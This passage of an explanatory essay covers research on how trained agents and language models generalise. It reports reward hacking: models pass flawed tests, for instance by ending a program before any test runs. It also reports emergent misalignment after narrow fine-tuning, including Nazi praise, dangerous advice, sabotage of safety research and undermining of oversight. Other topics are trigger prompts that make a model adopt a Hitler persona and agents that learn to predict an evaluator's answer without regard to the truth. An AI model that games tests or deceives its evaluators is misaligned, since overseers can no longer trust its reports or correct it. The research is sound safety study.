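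The share of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to its goal, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

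As with the waterbirds, a few exceptions in training had a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The agents might have learned to head for the wall beside the coin rather than to reach the right-hand end. Their training method used one component to choose moves and another to estimate future reward. The estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it got that far. So the two components had generalised differently from the same reward.

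### Mazes with coloured shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use the sequence of tasks an agent had trained on to predict which goal it would pursue. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes, which they saw as small pictures. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, in black, red or blue.

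Brown and Young trained twelve agents, each on one of these twelve objects. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents. Another 190 training pipelines, in which the maze could also contain a distractor object that gave no reward, brought the total to 298 agents.

Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24, which included one colour and two shapes that had never been goals. Each agent played 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if either. An agent's "preference" for an object here means only how often it reached that object first.

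These preferences could have been inconsistent, with an agent choosing crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave each object *A* a score *V*_A for each agent and assumed that

P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring 73% of the time, the red cross scores 1 point higher. If it also chooses the blue ring over a black diamond 73% of the time, the red cross scores 2 points higher than the black diamond, so the agent should choose the red cross over the black diamond 88% of the time. The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

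Brown and Young stress that the training objective did not require such coherence. But the coherence needn't involve anything as elaborate as a ranking of goals, because a network would pass the test if its tendency to approach an object depended mainly on what the object looked like.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, but the influence varied considerably between particular shapes and colours. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour had more influence than shape in a similar maze. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both experiments used convolutional networks,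 the standard design for images, so the preference for shape or colour depended on more than the network's design, as did the preference for shape or texture.

Agents also kept their preferences for earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first made the agent learn less about the second goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross preferred red things even more strongly than before, but preferred crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already reach the new goal by its colour, so it had little to gain from learning its shape, much as in gradient starvation. The training curves fit this explanation. Rewards usually dropped when the goal changed, but in some pipelines they didn't, because the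 new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates training on those. An object is a list *φ* of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape. The ten latent numbers form a list *w*, and the value of the object to the agent is

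*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

The saliency matrix *S* sets how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)).

The simulation then changes *w* by gradient steps that increase

*J* = *p* + τ*h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second term is largest at *p* = 0.5, so it keeps the simulated agent from reaching the goal every time. The gradient is zero when the goal's value *v* is 1/τ, so learning stops there. The second stage starts with the final *w* from the first. With a distractor, the agent has three possible outcomes instead of two, and the gradient steps also change the distractor's value.

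An outer loop adjusts *S*, τ and a common starting value for *w* until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. All agents share these 57 numbers. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a fully learned goal a value of 1.43 and a probability of 0.81.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces persistence and blocking. Suppose all features start at zero, "cross" gains value twice as fast as "red" or "diamond" (roughly the fitted proportions), and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.5. Training on the first goal in the second row, a red diamond, raises "red" and "diamond" to 0.75 each. The red cross then starts at 0.75 because it is red, and training adds the remaining 0.75 by raising "red" by 0.25 and "cross" by 0.5.

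| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the first two of these agents face a choice between a red ring and a blue cross, the first goes to the cross 62% of the time when it reaches either object, and the second goes to the ring equally often, although both trained last on the same goal. The order matters too, since "cross" ends up with twice the value when it comes first. Brown and Young observed an order effect of this kind when the two goals shared a feature.

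They measured prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The table compares their method with simpler ones, first on pipelines held out from fitting and then on two-stage pipelines after fitting only to one-stage pipelines.

| Method | Held-out pipelines | Two-stage, fitted on one-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
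| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The early stages clearly matter, but their order adds little on average. The method's error on the full dataset was 0.151, fairly close to the limit for its type, since fitting one value per feature directly to each agent's observed choices gave 0.125.

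The fitted model picked the agent's more frequent choice in 87.71% of clear cases, measured on the same data used to fit it. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the higher figure comes from pairs of objects that the agent seldom pursued. The evidence covers only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed per pipeline. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit a goal such as "a helpful answer".

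### From ratings to a reward model

No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so developers of language models ask people to compare answers. They then train a second network, a reward model, to predict the comparisons, and use its output as the reward. The usual formula is the one Brown and Young used for mazes, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives answers *A* and *B* the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, then

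P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

and the loss for each comparison is −log of the probability given to the answer that the rater chose.

Suppose a reward model has only two weights, one for correctness (1 or 0) and one for length in hundreds of words. A rater prefers a correct answer of 300 words to a wrong one of 100 words. The answers differ by 1 in correctness and 2 in length, so a gradient step of size 1 from zero sets the weights to 0.5 and 1. The model then gives a correct answer of 100 words a score of 1.5 and a wrong answer of 200 words a score of 2. It predicts that raters would choose the wrong answer 62% of the time, even though no rater favoured length itself.

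One comparison can reverse this. If a rater chooses the short correct answer over the longer wrong one, the next step changes the weights to 1.12 for correctness and 0.38 for each 100 words, and the short answer's predicted share rises from 38% to 68%. But length still has a positive weight, so a wrong answer of 500 words would score 1.89, above the 1.50 for the correct answer of 100 words.

That matters because the language model trains on these scores, and training can lead it to produce answers unlike any that the raters compared. Developers limit this with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write out this objective for rewards that a program can check, and the form is the same for a reward model:

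*J* = E[*r*(*X*, *Y*)] − β E[log(P(*Y* | *X*) / P_ref(*Y* | *X*))]

Here *X* is the question, *Y* the answer, P the model in training and P_ref the earlier version. The best possible P multiplies each answer's probability under P_ref by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the wrong 500-word answer and the correct 100-word answer were equally likely under P_ref, the wrong one becomes about 1.5 times as likely as the correct one when β = 1, and about 49 times as likely when β = 0.1. A small error in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on the language model.

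In this example, the reward model favoured length because of which answers the raters happened to compare, so more varied comparisons would weaken that preference. A reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user in the same way, but this preference can also come from the raters themselves. If they tend to mark down answers that contradict the user, even correct ones, then a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will also favour agreement. More ratings of the same kind would strengthen this tendency.

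### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Developers can also fine-tune a language model on written solutions, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This method, usually called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the solutions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on two tasks, giving both methods the same starting model, with 11 billion weights, and equal computation.

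In the first task, the model had to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. The instructions stated the current rule each time. The table shows the share of card problems solved and the share of navigation steps that were correct under the new rules.

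| Task | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The same contrast appeared with unfamiliar images. After training on cards with black suits, the model's success rate on cards with red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with imitation.

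Other differences between the training setups complicate the comparison in the table. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already received some imitation training. Without that first stage, every run failed because the model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. When the first stage had gone on too long, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rule. Reinforcement learning also gave the model several attempts at each problem, with feedback from a checking program after each one. On the text version of the card game, ten rounds of checking raised success under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for a single round.

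Imitation may also have failed because of the training examples. If every example follows the same rule, a model can fit them all without using the rule stated in the instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure to instructions that never changed during training. Varying them led to good generalisation to new instructions, and adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems. With both changes, imitation matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks.

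Training length also affects generalisation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, a model with 14 billion weights had improved at mathematics but gained little, or got worse, on several other tasks. Over eight passes, performance on many of those tasks first fell and then rose above the starting level. The model's score went from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming.

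With the number of training steps fixed, more varied data did not always give better results. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8%. Ren and colleagues also found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without gaining the benefits, and that training on long reasoning made models more likely to answer harmful requests. They didn't run reinforcement learning for comparison, so their results show that imitation can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning.

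Hou and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation on a model with 7 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the model's average score on other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per problem improved that score less. But reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, including the failed ones. Its algorithm scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

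Hou and colleagues therefore gave imitation more data. Imitation performed almost as well as reinforcement learning when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found. It performed equally well when about 98,000 incorrect attempts were added, perhaps because failed attempts still contain useful steps. A mixture in which 10% of the solutions came from a larger model did better than reinforcement learning.

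The other 90% came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore matched reinforcement learning by training on its outputs, which is good evidence that much of the advantage lies in the examples but doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to the data, and tries to close it by filtering the examples used for imitation.

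Some of the gap may come from how the models format their answers rather than how well they reason. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model that imitated one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the imitating model probably often failed to state its answer in the expected form.

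### Indistinguishable goals

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent whose goal is the coin does as well as one whose goal is to reach the right-hand end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general argument. It calls training ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, the same policies (ways of choosing actions) are best for both. If a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, it may then return one that pursues the second goal outside training and does very badly by the first.

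Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty, which they define as giving the answer that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. For example, a network might learn to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the network could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator. They prove that training may produce one even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as the evaluator would make a mistake in some other situation.

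If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that is optimal by the training objective is an evaluation simulator. An example would be raters regularly marking down correct answers that contradict the user.

The proofs assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of a variable. More importantly, the result for error-free training assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that are optimal in training over the others. This resembles the no-free-lunch theorem's assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Real training doesn't meet this condition. Brown and Young could predict which goals their agents would pursue because training favoured some features over others. The theorem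 therefore shows that feedback alone can't guarantee an honest agent, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce a dishonest one.

Real agents are also not optimal, so they can generalise worse than the theorem implies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese vary within a region around that corner, so that finding the cheese was no longer equivalent to reaching the corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

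The impossibility result applies only to training based solely on an agent's behaviour. A method that also used the network's internal representations might be able to favour an honest agent over an evaluation simulator that gives the same answers in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest testing this in future experiments.

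## How fine-tuning changes concepts a language model already has

Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their preference for an old goal when trained on a new one. A language model has had far more training than those agents before fine-tuning begins. Next-token prediction over trillions of tokens has already given it representations of topics, styles and kinds of author. A few thousand more examples can't create many new representations, but they can change how much the model relies on existing ones.

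### How a narrow lesson can spread

Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer on some topic depends on the score

*s* = *a* + *ku*

Here *a* is a weight for that topic alone, and *u* is a weight that all topics share. *k* is how strongly the model's representation encodes the feature that *u* multiplies, such as signs of a reckless or hostile author. The formula from the crockery network turns the score *s* into a probability. If *s* starts at −4 on every topic, 1.8% of answers are harmful at first.

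Fine-tuning on harmful code raises the score for code from −4 to 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Each gradient step moves the shared weight *u* by *k* times as much as it moves the code weight *a*, and the score multiplies *u* by *k* again. The shared weight therefore accounts for *k*²/(1 + *k*²) of the rise, and the score for every other topic rises by that same amount. The probability of a harmful medical answer goes from 1.8% to 5.7% if *k* is 0.5, 27% if *k* is 1, and 69% if *k* is 2. The training data contains no medicine in any of these cases, and changing only the code weight would have fitted it just as well.

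### Insecure code and its stated purpose

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of such spreading in 2025. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the training data consisted of Python tasks to which the assistant always replied with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning. After fine-tuning on 6,000 such examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

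A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most answers were therefore not counted as misaligned, and the rate depends heavily on the choice of questions.

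Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. Because the second dataset contained the same insecure code as the original, learning to write such code can't be the whole cause of the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the original data implies a malicious assistant, whereas a legitimate request gives the assistant a harmless reason to write the same code.

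A less psychological reading is also possible, in which a request for insecure code makes insecure code probable before any training and so leaves less to learn. If the score for code starts at 1 instead of −4, training has to raise it by only 1, and with *k* = 1 the harmful medical answers reach 2.9% instead of 27%. Dubiński and colleagues found some evidence for this in models trained to give false trivia answers under a prompt that asked for them. The less probable the training answers were before training, the more misalignment appeared later under related prompts.

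The two readings are hard to separate, and the control is less conclusive than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the teaching data, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a remark about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect (0.3%). In GPT-4.1, then, the stated purpose had limited much of the change to prompts that resembled the training data.

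Nadaf tried the comparison on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and measured the first training step. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with a teaching purpose did. The difference was about 7% of the push they had in common, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The original contrast therefore did not reappear, and it may depend on using a larger model.

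Diluting the harmful data also confines misalignment to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chats, and fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) asked for the answer as a Python string. In another dataset, recipes contained poison only if they contained fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. No recipe mentioned boredom or trips, so the model had generalised both to new kinds of harm and to a wider range of cues than fish dishes.

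### Persona representations

If narrow training acts on a concept the model already has, that concept should be detectable inside the network. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it in GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects also produced broad misalignment, and training on correct advice didn't. When someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

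Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They built it from text like GPT-4o's pretraining data, and it had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and added or subtracted each one while the model was writing. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

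Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment when the reward favoured wrong answers. Because rewards carry far less detail than 6,000 written answers, Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Nadaf located the representation before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer didn't change, the difference between the representations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this for four subjects, and the differences largely shared the same few directions.

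Removing those directions from the model's representations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the directions can carry broad misalignment. It is weaker evidence about how misalignment spreads from the narrow behaviour in the training data, because removing the directions also prevented the model from learning that behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show which part of what the model learns spreads to other behaviour.

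Separately trained models also seem to change in similar places. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, by how strongly they are linked to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

### Rewards for exploiting flawed tests

Training sets of deliberately insecure code are artificial. Developers are more likely to teach a model something harmful by accident, by rewarding it for passing tests that it can pass without solving the problem. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid found in 2025 that models trained on exploitable coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

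Jose and Stastny reproduced a version of this with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that a correct solution would fail. The model could still earn the reward, for instance by ending the program before any test ran, and the prompt hinted at such tricks. The misalignment score combined automated audits with two invented office scenarios, including one where the model could frame a colleague for a legal violation. The score rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but not in training runs where the model never discovered how.

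One remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompt but not the reward. Developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. Jose and Stastny's prompt included the line "Your only goal is to pass the tests". The model still learned to exploit the tests, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to do so. As with the code for teaching, only the description of the behaviour had changed.

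Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this description in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then endorsed this view, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, scoring 0.37–0.55 across runs compared with 0.25–0.36. Other synthetic documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, did make the trained model express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add an association but do not easily override one established in pretraining. The model's statements about reward hacking were also a poor predictor of how it would generalise from it.

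Results on reward hacking vary between setups. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, though deception and attempts to undermine oversight increased. Jose and Stastny cite a replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

Even when inoculation works, a cue may still trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset of harmless personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. A model trained on them called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the format of the training data. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training brought the rate close to zero in most runs, but using the same prompt at test time raised it to nearly 100%. The model also called itself Hitler at substantial rates when given the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters",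 which means the opposite but shares most of the words.

### Distance from the default persona

The prompt used during fine-tuning may affect whether the learned behaviour also appears under other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model has a default persona, which it shows without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should therefore change behaviour under all prompts, while training under one that evokes a very different persona should have a more local effect.

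To measure closeness, they fed the model 10,000 passages of web text after each prompt and averaged its representations at the last input token. If *μ*(*p*) is the average for prompt *p* and *μ*(0) the average for the default, the distance is

*d* = 1 − cos(*μ*(*p*), *μ*(0))

averaged over a range of layers. It is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They calculated it before fine-tuning, so it could serve as a prediction.

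Zhao and colleagues then taught two small models four behaviours (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and reward hacking), each under fifteen different prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The training prompt's distance from the default correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so more distant prompts tended to confine what the model learned.

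A correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the distance. Using unrelated web text, they trained the model to respond under one prompt, "Playful Mentor", as it would under another. Then they taught it the target behaviours under the Playful Mentor prompt. The table shows the distance after the first stage and the narrowness, in percentage points, after the second.

| Playful Mentor first matched to | Distance | Goblins | Flattery | Reward hacking |
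|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| "Amnesiac" | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| "Angel" | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| "Competitor" | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Matching the prompt to the default made reward hacking spread completely and flattery almost completely. The goblin behaviour stayed mostly where the model had learned it, even though the distance to the default had shrunk by 94%. Closeness to the default therefore matters more for some behaviours than for others. Zhao and colleagues use distance to rank prompts, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread.

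Flattery learned under other prompts also spread more widely when the model had first learned the goblin behaviour under the default prompt, with narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Narrowness fell even more when both stages taught the same behaviour, but those results are weaker evidence about personas because the first stage had already taught that behaviour under the default prompt.

The theory also suggests that penalising changes in the model's answers under the default prompt, while it trains under another, would limit spreading. When Qwen3-4B learned reward hacking from written examples, this penalty cut the rate of reward hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In reinforcement learning on coding problems, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%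 with the penalty, 45.4% without it and 38.0% before training.

The reinforcement learning result is useful, but it isn't a clear case of confinement, because reward hacking also disappeared under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, so there was little reward hacking to reinforce. All their contexts were fixed system prompts, so it remains unknown whether the distance also predicts spreading from a context that builds up over a long conversation.

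### Sports teams and political beliefs

If fine-tuning strengthens whatever character the data suggests, training a model on even trivial preferences might also change its beliefs. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B. Terry fine-tuned one copy on 98 examples to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and another on 99 examples to name teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative. Both models were then asked to rate, on a scale from 0 to 9, their support for nine political positions and parties.

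Both models moved away from the original in similar ways and in no consistent political direction, so the expected split did not appear. Both gave answers more supportive of gun rights and of abortion than the original's. The original had put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the new models spread theirs over several.

Both models changed in this way, so the regional content of the data can't explain it. Terry suggests that they may have learned simply to state opinions, since every training example stated one and the original model usually says it has none. They had also become less coherent. Asked to explain a rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said that it had meant 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. One model per region and nine questions are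 too few to rule out a weak regional effect. But the study does show that fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen the association that is obvious to a person, and that a model's answers can change a lot without a change in its character.

### The same data at different checkpoints

How a model generalises can depend as much on its own state as on the data. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many checkpoints (copies saved throughout pretraining) of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. In one test, the prompt contained 32 solved sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new sum. The solved sums were consistent with both continuing the sequence and doing the arithmetic. If the list stopped at 3 and the new sum were 68 − 60, a model that continued the sequence would answer 4, and one that did the arithmetic would answer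 8.

OLMo3-32B answered 81% of these questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The rule it applied to new cases switched and then switched back, even though the checkpoints came from the same run on randomly shuffled data.

Similar swings appeared in other tests. In one, the prompt gave about ninety harmless facts about a famous person. When the facts were about Hitler, the model named him about 90% of the time from two trillion tokens of training onwards, but its accuracy on further questions about his life varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

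Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the swings. Scores on ten common datasets were stable, so the model wasn't erratic in general. The swings remained when they measured probabilities instead of counting right answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. A single further training step barely changed the answers, which rules out sensitivity to one step. But the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, and steady change over many steps could still switch the model from one rule to another.

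They then fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the representations connecting insecure code with other bad behaviour break and recover during pretraining. The earlier formula shows how such changes could reverse the effect. If code uses the shared weight with strength *k* and medicine uses it with strength *m*, the part of the rise that reaches medicine is *km*/(1 + *k*²). This is zero when either strength is zero and negative when the strengths have opposite signs.

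The results of other kinds of fine-tuning also depended on the checkpoint. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint that did well on the simple tests and one that did badly, then gave both the same training on mathematics. The first, taken at 4.5 trillion tokens, scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions, and the second, taken at 4.9 trillion, scored 29.8%.

They propose that the switching occurs because general rules and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent data determines which prevails. In a small trial, they continued pretraining on data that had favoured either arithmetic or the counting pattern in the original run, and the model then stayed with the favoured rule. This supports the role of the data more than the idea of limited capacity. A checkpoint also does not consistently favour general rules or shallow patterns across tests, since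 success on one set of film reviews with swapped labels correlated at only 0.43 with success on another set.

### Competing explanations

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the reason for such broad generalisation "remains contested". They distinguish accounts that attribute it to a persona inside the model, to the intent the data implies, or to the training process. These accounts are hard to compare because each is based on different models and datasets.

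The persona and implied-intent explanations are fairly easy to reconcile. Harmful answers may be evidence about the kind of author who writes them, and the persona directions may store the model's estimate of that author. If so, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. Nadaf fine-tuned a model on a fixed number of harmful examples divided among four subjects, and found more broad misalignment than in a model made by merging the weight changes from fine-tuning on each subject separately. The greater variety of the data explained only part of the difference.

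A single "bad persona" is too simple an explanation, though. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different mixes of misbehaviour. They also note that the measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds.

The training process affects how broadly a model generalises what it learns. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more severely affected. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so the paper recommends stopping training early. This avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

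Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular relationship in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. After training on bad medical advice, the rate of unsafe answers about home repairs followed from the rate of unsafe medical answers by

Φ⁻¹(*p*(repairs)) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*(medical))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Roughly the same *α* and *β* fitted all five models. Training for less time or penalising large weights moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening the lesson itself. Home repairs are also much closer to medical advice than Betley and colleagues' questions were, which may be why the effect appeared in every model.

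Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. It was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Suppose 50% of medical answers and 10% of repair answers are unsafe. If unsafe medical answers then rise to 84%, unsafe repair answers rise to 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers changed. An account based only on what the data implies about its author would not predict a difference between layers, since the data is the same.

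The persona account has the best causal evidence, because adding or removing a few directions changes behaviour on many topics. It explains what narrow fine-tuning can act on, but how far the effects spread also depends on the training prompt, which layers change and the model's prior state. The OLMo3 checkpoints could be used to test the account. If it is right, the strength of the persona directions at each checkpoint, measured before fine-tuning, should predict whether training on insecure code makes that checkpoint more misaligned or slightly safer.

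## Meaning as social use and extension by family resemblance

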